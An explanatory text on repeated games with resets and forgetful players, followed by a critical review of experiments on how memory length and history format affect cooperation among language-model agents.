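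In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a reset date can act as the end of the game. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. After a reset, both players begin again as if they had never met.

If both players know that the reset comes after round ten, neither can lose anything later by defecting in that round, so both defect whatever happened before. Neither can then use round ten to reward cooperation in round nine, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. Each earns 10 over the ten rounds before discounting, instead of 30. The same happens after every reset.

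An uncertain reset date doesn't sustain cooperation if everyone knows the latest round in which the reset could come. If it is sure to come by the end of round ten, both players would defect in that round, so they would also defect in round nine, and so on back to the first round. In theory, this happens even if the latest possible date is a thousand rounds away. Battigalli lists the lack of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma among the theory's unintuitive predictions, so real agents probably wouldn't always reason this far back.

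### Random resets

Cooperation can survive if the reset comes after each round with the same probability h. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect until the next reset. Let G be the difference between the value of a clean record and the value of a record with a defection. The difference is 2 in the present round and continues only if no reset comes, so

G = 2 + 0.9 × (1 − h) × G

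A player who defects gains 2 immediately but loses 0.9 × (1 − h) × G from the next round on. The loss is at least as large as the gain if 0.9 × (1 − h) is at least 0.5, so h can be at most about 0.44.

| Chance of reset per round | Average rounds until a reset | Gain from defecting | Cost of the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Never | 2 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2 | 2.3 |
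| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

Cooperation can survive random resets that come every two or three rounds on average, but not a single reset on a date that everyone knows. An operator who wants agents to cooperate should avoid announcing when resets will happen.

### An agent without a clock

Suppose the resets come every ten rounds, but the agent can't tell how many rounds have passed. Its harness shows it only whether anyone has defected since the last reset. The agent can't be shown a full log, because it could count the entries.

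If neither player has a clock, both can cooperate in all ten rounds, because neither can tell which round is the last. A player who defects in a random round gains 2 but loses about 6.3 on average from later punishment. With these payoffs, cooperation is possible as long as the resets are at least four rounds apart.

Cooperation mostly survives even if the partner can count rounds. The partner then defects in round ten, when the agent can no longer punish it. It doesn't defect in round nine, because it would gain 2 there but lose 3.6 by giving up the chance to exploit the agent in round ten. The agent knows its partner will defect in round ten, but it can't tell when that round has come. If it defected in a random round, it would gain 1.9 on average and lose about 4.6. So it keeps cooperating and earns 27 per cycle before discounting, while its partner earns 32. If both could count rounds,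 each would earn 10.

The agent still needs its record of defections. If it lost that too, it couldn't punish them, and its partner would defect in every round. With random resets, a clock makes no difference, because each round the agent reaches has the same chance of being the last before a reset.

### Automata that can't count to the end

Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that limited memory can support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. In his model, each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal states and plays one action in each. If the machines are too small to count the rounds, cooperating in every round can be an equilibrium.

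In the ten-round game, the strategy "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect" needs only two states. To exploit it, a machine must cooperate for some time and then defect, which takes a new state for every round it waits. With eight states, the machine has to start defecting by round eight or not at all. Defecting in round eight gains 2 but loses about 3.4 over the last two rounds, so it isn't worthwhile. With nine states, the machine could wait until round nine, where defecting gains 2 and loses only 1.8.

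Real agents are seldom this limited, because the number of the current round takes up only a few characters of text. The theorem applies to a language-model agent only if its operator withholds that number or the agent can't use it reliably.

In 1986, Ariel Rubinstein studied players that prefer simpler machines when the payoffs are equal. This preference undermines the two-state strategy. When both players cooperate forever, neither machine enters its punishing state, so each player would remove that state to simplify its machine. Its opponent could then defect without being punished. Punishments therefore survive only if the machines use them from time to time. An operator could make the same mistake by deleting a prompt instruction that tells an agent to punish defection, because the agent has never needed it.

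In 1989, Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin studied bounded recall in games where one outcome is best for both players. Each player believes there is a small chance that the other follows some fixed strategy with bounded recall. Every equilibrium in which neither player randomises then gives payoffs close to those of the best outcome. An opponent with bounded recall can't punish a move forever, so a player loses little by trying for the good outcome. The result doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player would rather exploit the other than cooperate.

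### Sequential equilibrium for forgetful players

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that a player would never carry out. Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson defined in 1982, excludes these threats. It gives each player beliefs at every information set and requires the player's strategy to be optimal from there on, even in situations that never arise. The definition assumes perfect recall. *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2016) calls this assumption unreasonable for software agents because it generally requires far too much memory.

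A one-player game from Piccione and Rubinstein shows what goes wrong without it. Chance picks left or right with equal probability, and the agent sees the result. It can stop and get 2, or continue. If it continues, it forgets what chance picked and has to choose left or right itself:

| Chance picked | Agent stops | Agent continues and chooses left | Agent continues and chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
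| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

The best plan, with an average payoff of 3, is to stop after left, continue after right, and then choose right. But an agent that sees left will want to abandon this plan, because continuing and choosing left would yield 3 instead of 2. It can't switch reliably, because it won't remember the switch when it makes the later choice. If it then follows the original plan and chooses right, it gets −6.

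Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, therefore define an equilibrium for players who commit to a strategy before the game. The strategy must be optimal even in situations that never arise, but the players compare it only with strategies that don't depend on information they will have forgotten. The agent above then has no reason to abandon its plan. In their 2016 version, Halpern and Pass note that this definition suits a player that chooses an algorithm and loses utility for its complexity, as in Rubinstein's work. They also discuss a different definition for agents that reconsider during play, which raises harder questions about what the agent knows.

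An agent that commits to a strategy also has to remember it. Suppose the payoffs after right become −6 for choosing left and 3 for choosing right. Two plans are then equally good: continuing only after left and then choosing left, or continuing only after right and then choosing right. Each has an average payoff of 2.5. An agent that forgets which plan it picked can't work it out from the rules, so Halpern and Pass suggest that it might prudently stop in both cases and take 2. An operator can avoid this loss by writing the plan into the agent's standing instructions.

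Hillas and Kvasov instead let a player consider changing its choices at several information sets together. The player must then use the beliefs it would hold if it learned only that play had reached at least one of those sets. In their coordination example, this method selects the better plan, even though each self had no reason to change its choice alone when the payoff was 1.

### Which equilibrium concepts still agree?

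A perfect equilibrium is one that survives when players have a tiny chance of making any possible mistake. If players forget nothing, every perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, worked out how much players must remember for each of these relationships to hold.

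| What every player remembers | Is every perfect equilibrium sequential? | Is every sequential equilibrium a Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | Yes |
| Everything it observed, but perhaps not what it did | Yes | Yes |
| Less, but it loses observations only by forgetting its own actions | Not always | Yes |
| Even less | Not always | Not always |

The third row describes A-loss recall. According to *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a player with A-loss recall can use mixed strategies to play as if it had perfect recall, but a player with a worse memory can't. The player can infer its past actions from the complete plan it drew at random before play, and so recover any information it lost by forgetting them.

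The stop-or-continue game belongs in the last row. The agent forgets what chance did, and remembering its own action wouldn't help, because it chose "continue" in both cases. In a similar game from Kline, the only sequential equilibrium has an expected payoff of 3/2, although another plan has an expected payoff of 2. Sequential equilibrium requires the player to do its best in the rest of the game, but this doesn't guarantee the best result for the whole game. Every perfect equilibrium is still a Nash equilibrium, whatever the players forget.

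An agent that deletes its own past actions before it deletes any observations, as in Semenov and Dorofeev's procedure, stays in the second row as long as it has deleted only actions. A memory window that drops whole rounds can put the agent in the last row.

### Small chances of forgetting

Even a tiny chance of forgetting can change which equilibria survive. In *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection*, Ayres (1998) studies players who sometimes confuse two situations where they have the same options. In one example, player 1 either keeps an indivisible good or gives it to player 2, and player 2 then accepts or rejects the allocation. If player 2 rejects it, neither player gets anything.

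When player 1 keeps the good, player 2 gets nothing either way, so it can threaten to reject without losing anything. But if there is any chance that player 2 has confused this situation with one where it was given the good, accepting becomes strictly better. The threat then fails, and player 1 can safely keep the good. Forgetting removes an equilibrium here, whereas in the entry game it allowed an extra strategy to survive.

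*Games with Small Forgetfulness* (Squintani, 1999) considers players who remember their own past but may forget that an opponent has a certain option. Players from two large populations meet at random, and they are more likely to forget options they haven't seen anyone use. In one of the games, player 1 can trust player 2, who can honour the trust or cheat. If player 2 cheats, player 1 can accept the loss or start a costly fight.

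| What happens | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 doesn't trust | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 honours the trust | 2 | 2 |
| Player 2 cheats, player 1 accepts | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 cheats, player 1 fights | −1 | −1 |

By backward induction, player 1 would accept being cheated, so player 2 would cheat, and player 1 therefore doesn't trust player 2. Nobody then sees anyone accept a loss, and some members of population 2 forget that player 1 might accept one. They expect cheating to start a fight, so they would honour the trust. If each member has a 1% chance of forgetting per meeting, half of them will have forgotten after about 69 meetings. From then on, player 1 does better by trusting.

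The process stops there. The players who still know that player 1 can accept a loss now cheat, and they see player 1 accept one every time, so they don't forget. The others honour the trust and never find out. Population 1 still averages about 1 per meeting, but population 2 averages about 2.5 instead of 1. A smaller chance of forgetting slows the process but leads to nearly the same result.

A single round of forgetting can also be enough to change how everyone plays. In another of Squintani's games, player 1 has a safe action, C, which gives it a payoff of 2 and player 2 a payoff of 0. C is best as long as player 1 is unsure whether player 2 will choose D or E. A player 1 that has forgotten one of these options becomes sure of the other and stops playing C. Player 2 prefers E against anyone who doesn't play C, so even a few forgetful opponents make it always choose E. Players who have forgotten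 nothing foresee this and stop playing C too, which raises the payoffs to 3 for player 1 and 2 for player 2.

A summary that drops options nobody has used recently could have similar effects on language-model agents. But Squintani's results depend on players reaching a new equilibrium each time their awareness changes, and real agents may not adjust that well.

### When forgetting makes harsh punishment credible

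Thomadsen and Bhardwaj (2011), in *Cooperation in games with forgetfulness*, find that forgetting can help or hinder cooperation between firms. It weakens their ability to punish a firm that breaks an agreement. But under some conditions it makes severe punishments credible, including ones that leave a firm with less than its minmax payoff, and it makes breaking the agreement less effective. Forgetful firms can then sometimes cooperate where firms with perfect recall could not.

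In one simple example of how this could happen, two agents must punish each other for k rounds after any defection and then return to cooperation. Each gets −2 per round while punishing and 3 per round while cooperating. An agent that refuses to take part in a punishing round gets 0 for that round, but the k rounds start over. With a discount factor of 0.9, having m punishing rounds left is worth 50 × 0.9ᵐ − 20.

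An agent that sees the count can always get 0 by refusing in every round, so it will refuse if the punishment is worth less than 0 at the start. The punishment can therefore last at most eight rounds. Suppose instead that a program counts the rounds and tells the agents only that the punishment is still going on. A 19-round punishment is worth about −13 at the start, but an agent that doesn't know how many rounds are left averages over all 19 possibilities and gets about 0.5. Refusing once would restart the count, which is worth about −12, so the agent continues.

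This works only if the agent follows causal decision theory. An evidential agent that uses double halving would refuse, because it would compare the whole punishment, worth −13, with refusing every time, worth 0.

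## What do language models do in repeated games when their memory is lengthened, cut or edited?

Language models usually cooperate more when they can see a few past rounds than when they can see none. With longer records, cooperation by small open-weight models often falls again. Researchers have tested stronger models mainly with memory windows of two to four rounds, and the length made little difference as long as the partner stayed the same. A fall in cooperation isn't by itself evidence against the Bayesian model, because a correct Bayesian agent can also cooperate less when it remembers more.

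### From no history to 80 rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play each other in four repeated games. In each game, defecting can pay more in a single round, but everyone does better if everyone cooperates:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** each player gets 200 for mutual cooperation and 100 for mutual defection, and one that defects against a cooperator gets 300.
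- **Public Goods Game:** each of three players keeps a point or puts it in a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** each of two players claims 2, 3, 4 or 5. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
- **Trust Game:** each player gets 10 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, and betraying a cooperator can pay 20.

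The seven models ranged from Mistral-7B to gpt-oss-120B. The prompt included the rules, the round number, and the moves and payoffs of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, along with instructions to maximise long-run payoff and to reason in writing before choosing. Each combination of model, game and history length had three runs.

Showing a model no history works like resetting it before every move. Across the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation averaged 23% with no history, 77% with two visible rounds and 50% with 80. The table below gives the cooperation rate with two visible rounds, then with 80.

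| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods Game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
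| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 settings as "memory cursed" and the other ten as "memory immune". In the 18 cursed settings, cooperation fell by 3 to 85 percentage points between two and 80 rounds of memory, with a median fall of 39. Half of the immune settings are in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where five of the models cooperated in almost every round once they could see any history. Their records contained almost no defections, so these settings don't show how the models would have reacted to a history of defection.

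A low cooperation rate can also make an outcome look worse than it was. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B almost stopped claiming 5 in the Traveler's Dilemma, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 because it mostly claimed 4 instead. When gpt-oss-20B's cooperation collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its average payoff fell proportionally further, from 189 to 114, close to the 100 for permanent defection.

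### How long did each game last?

Liu and colleagues describe 500-round interactions, but they also write that each interaction continued with probability 0.99 after every round, up to 500 rounds. Under that rule, the average game would last about 99 rounds, and fewer than 1% of games would reach round 500.

Other details suggest that every run lasted 500 rounds. One of the published reasoning samples comes from round 500, and the reported total of 378,000 reasoning traces equals 7 models × 4 games × 9 history lengths × 3 runs × 500 rounds. So the 99% probably appeared only in the prompt. It still affects the incentives, much as the chance of a random reset did earlier.

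If the games did last 500 rounds, even an agent with the longest window (80 rounds) couldn't see 419 of the 499 earlier rounds by the final round. Such an agent started losing information in round 82, so the experiment compares different degrees of bounded recall and doesn't include perfect recall. The agents weren't absentminded, since they always knew the round number.

### Would a Bayesian cooperate less with more memory?

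Extra memory can't make a lone player's best plan worse, but it can make a Bayesian agent cooperate less. Suppose the agent in the running example cooperates whenever it gives the opponent at least a 0.3 probability of being reliable. With no history, it puts that probability at 0.5, so it always cooperates. After ten rounds, it cooperates only if the opponent has done so at least seven times, which happens with 99% of reliable opponents and 17% of coin-flippers. Its cooperation rate falls from 100% to 58% because it can now identify most coin-flippers and stop cooperating with them.

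If an agent's payoff falls when it has more memory, that would be evidence of a mistake in a one-player problem, but not necessarily in a game, as the example of Alice and the investment bot showed. That example depends on Alice knowing what the bot remembers, but in this experiment each agent's prompt included only how much history that agent could see.

Bayesian players could also end up in a different equilibrium. One strategy, which needs only one round of history, is to cooperate if everyone cooperated in the previous round and defect otherwise. If all players follow it and another round is 99% likely, nobody gains by deviating in any of the four games. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the players remember. Both high and low cooperation are therefore possible in equilibrium at every history length from one round upwards, so the decline alone can't refute Bayesian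 play.

Liu and colleagues always had copies of the model play each other, so any change in one player's behaviour also changed what the other had to respond to. A cleaner test would pair the model with an opponent whose strategy is fixed. If the model then earned less with a longer window, it would be using the extra information badly.

### Replacing real rounds with fabricated cooperation

A longer history adds both text and information. To separate their effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the most recent with fabricated rounds of mutual cooperation. The table gives cooperation rates in the Trust Game. Its first column comes from the main experiment, where the prompt included only two rounds of history.

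| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 40 fabricated, 40 real | 78 fabricated, 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 11% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 29% | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 32% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 29% | 45% |

All five models cooperated more with 78 fabricated rounds and two real ones than with the two-round history. Long prompts are therefore not always harmful, and a long record can support cooperation if it is a good one.

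A second version used the Traveler's Dilemma and mixed fabricated rounds of mutual defection with the cooperative ones, roughly in the proportions of real play. With two real rounds, gpt-oss-20B cooperated 42% of the time after a purely cooperative record and 3% after a mixed one. Mistral-7B fell from 52% to 29%, and Gemma-3-12B from 99% to 94%.

These results rule out prompt length as the whole explanation, but they don't distinguish a Bayesian from a model that continues whatever pattern it reads. A Bayesian that believed the fabricated record would cooperate because the record is good evidence that its partner is trustworthy. An imitator would cooperate too, because the record also shows its own past moves as cooperative. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing only the partner's moves in some prompts and only the model's own moves in others.

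### Giving the players unequal memories

In another experiment, one player could see two rounds of history and its partner could see 80. In the Trust Game, the player with the longer history cooperated less in all five models. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 32% of the time as the short-memory player and 4% as the long-memory player. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-memory agent is the main obstacle to trust.

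The difference in roles could explain part of this gap. In the paper's version of the Trust Game, betraying a cooperator raises one player's payoff from 10 to 20 but lowers the other's from 10 to 6. Player 1 had the short memory in these matches and player 2 had the long one, so memory and role changed together.

The Public Goods Game gives all three players the same payoffs, which makes it the better test. One short-memory player met two with long memories:

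| Model | Player with 2 rounds | Players with 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 38% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 49% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64% | 59% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 91% | 90% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |

The gap is large for two models and small or absent for the others. The claim that long-memory agents spread distrust through a group also holds for only some models. Groups of three Llama-4-Scout-17B players cooperated 83% of the time when all had short memories, 89% when one had a long memory and 90% when two did.

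The matches with unequal memories show that a player's own history length can affect its behaviour, but not whether the effect is irrational. A long-memory player may have good evidence against its partner, or it may be exploiting that partner. Distinguishing the two would require each player's payoff as well as its cooperation rate.

Three runs per setting are also too few to measure some of these effects well. The cooperation rate among three long-memory copies of gpt-oss-20B was 5% in the main experiment but 21%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, in the comparison for this test.

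### Counting words and training on forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause in the models' written reasoning. They counted forward-looking expressions, such as "future" and "long-term", and history-following ones, such as "risk" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking expressions made up 50% of the expressions counted in immune settings and 34% in cursed ones.

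In a separate word count, gpt-oss-20B's use of cooperative words fell from 36 to 15 per thousand between two and 80 rounds, while its use of defensive words stayed at about 13 or 14. This suggests that the models became less inclined to cooperate but no more suspicious.

These word counts partly measure the decision they are supposed to explain. The forward-looking list includes "mutual cooperat" and "maintain cooperat", which a model is likely to write when it is about to cooperate. The history-following list includes "consistently", but in one of the published samples the model uses that word to explain why cooperation should continue. A Bayesian agent that sees a bad record would probably also write less about cooperation.

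The researchers therefore tried to change the reasoning style by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game, selected without filtering by the final move. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in the three games absent from the training data: from 85% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma, and 35% to 100% in the Trust Game.

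Since 98% of the reasoning filtered for this style ended in cooperation, the training may simply have taught the model to cooperate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this possibility but does not eliminate it. The transfer to games with different action labels shows that the model learned more than to pick a particular label, but it could still have learned a general preference for cooperating.

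Training another copy on cooperative decisions without forward-looking language would be a useful control. Testing the trained model against an opponent that exploits it would also help, because when copies play each other, an agent that always cooperates looks just as successful as one that cooperates conditionally.

### Removing the written reasoning

Models given the same history behaved very differently when the prompt asked for a move without an explanation. With 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated 8% of the time with written reasoning and 85% without it.

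For each model, Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation most, so the typical effect is smaller than in those figures. Across all 28 settings, average cooperation fell from 77% at two rounds to 50% at 80 with reasoning, and from 75% to 60% without it. Reasoning sometimes increased cooperation: at 80 rounds of the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 53% of the time when it reasoned and never when it didn't.

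The results without reasoning are anomalous at three rounds of history. Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time at that length and never at any other. Several other models' contribution rates also jump at three rounds, to levels similar to those in the runs with reasoning. The three-round runs may have differed in some way, but this wouldn't affect the comparison between two and 80 rounds.

Asking for an explanation is a more informative test of the Bayesian model than fabricating records. A Bayesian's best reply depends on its prior, its evidence and its payoffs, and the request adds no evidence about the partner. One could still defend the Bayesian model by assuming that the request changes the agent's prior, perhaps because the agent expects its partner to reason too. But then one Bayesian player can't represent the language model under both prompts.

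The more cooperative version doesn't necessarily follow Bayes' rule more closely. In the protein experiment described earlier, written reasoning brought models closer to the rule. Here it may have improved their beliefs while leading to a worse joint outcome.

### The same history as a transcript or a list

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) varied the form of the history without cutting it. In each of 40 rounds, eighteen GPT-4o agents chose a route between the same two places, and each route became slower as more agents used it. Some agents read a chat transcript that included their own earlier replies, while others read a list of results from every round. A program compiled the list, so no model selected what to leave out.

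In the game with two equally good routes, nine agents take each route in equilibrium. When the agents had lists, the less busy route carried about 40% of them on average, compared with only about 15% when they had transcripts. Agents with transcripts also switched routes more often. They seem to have reacted alike to the previous round, so most of them kept crowding onto one route.

A second game added a bridge between the two routes. Crossing it saves an agent at least 30 points a round, whatever the others do, so all 18 agents cross in equilibrium. The table shows how many crossed on average when the history reported payoffs.

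| What the history included | Transcript | List |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Only the agent's own choices | 8.3 | 15.9 |

In an earlier experiment with human players, the average was 14.8.

These results are harder to reconcile with Bayesian play than a fall in cooperation is. No other route is cheaper than the bridge, whatever the other agents choose in that round. An agent might still avoid the bridge to try to persuade others to do the same, since each would pay 300 instead of 360 if nobody crossed. But a Bayesian shouldn't change its mind about this because it sees the same results in a list rather than a transcript. The transcript also contains the agent's own earlier reasoning, but that adds no new evidence about the others.

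Telling agents how much they could have gained by choosing differently also moved them towards equilibrium in the bridge game. Equilibrium was worse for the group in that game, so play closer to it generally meant lower payoffs. Goodyear and colleagues didn't test shorter histories, and they used only GPT-4o.

### Stronger models with short windows

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The games were similar to those in *The Memory Curse*, but the models played against each other as well as against copies of themselves. On the paper's scale, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

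Without any mechanism to support cooperation, the average score was 0.07. It rose to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round and the last three rounds visible. The increase can't be attributed to memory alone, because repetition also means that a player's choices now can affect its later scores.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, memory windows of two, three and four rounds gave similar results when partners stayed together. Tewolde and colleagues note that Fontana and colleagues also found that window length made little difference. These results are consistent with *The Memory Curse*, where five of the seven models also cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma with either two or three visible rounds, and most of the larger falls in cooperation came with longer windows. It is unclear how these stronger models would respond to 80 rounds of a bad record.

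Longer records reduced cooperation when players changed partners every round. The average score was 0.32 when a player could see its partner's recent games, and 0.23 when it could also see the games of that partner's earlier partners. In theory, the extra records should help, because they can show whether someone defected without cause or to punish a defector. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may have trouble handling long histories.

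Models also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Partners without a history appear only in the first round, and by later rounds a model may have met defectors and lowered its estimate of how likely any partner is to cooperate. The difference is therefore not clear evidence that models respond wrongly to a partner's cooperation.

Some of the failures in repeated play came from particular models. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, the score for repeated play with the same partner rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

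### Agents that can move away

*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reports the steepest fall in cooperation with the shortest memories. The study placed 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on a simulated plane, where they could move around and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours for 500 steps. Each agent could see between zero and three past interactions with each neighbour. In one version, the prompts also assigned personality scores, such as high agreeableness or low neuroticism.

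| Past interactions visible | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The agents gathered in large cooperative clusters when they had no memory. When they remembered three interactions and had assigned personalities, they scattered and defected. Moving away made sense in this game because two players who both defected each lost more the closer they were, while an isolated agent lost nothing.

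Agents without memory could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, so remembering one interaction with a neighbour that had stayed nearby added at most one older move and its payoff. That alone seems too little evidence to justify a fall from 90% to 26%. But a small increase in distrust can spread through a population, since every defection gives the neighbours another reason to defect.

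Hishiki and colleagues found that sentences about the past became more negative as memory grew, even in the first 30 steps. They measured this with keywords and an automatic sentiment score, so an accurate statement that a neighbour had defected could count as negative. Their results come from a single model. An earlier version of the paper also included Gemma 3 4B, but the researchers removed those results pending further validation.

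The assigned personalities probably made memory more damaging to cooperation because some encouraged defection. Agreeable agents cooperated more and neurotic ones less, so agents in a mixed population had more defections to remember. Without assigned personalities, the agents were mostly cooperative, and about half of their moves were still cooperative even when they remembered three interactions.
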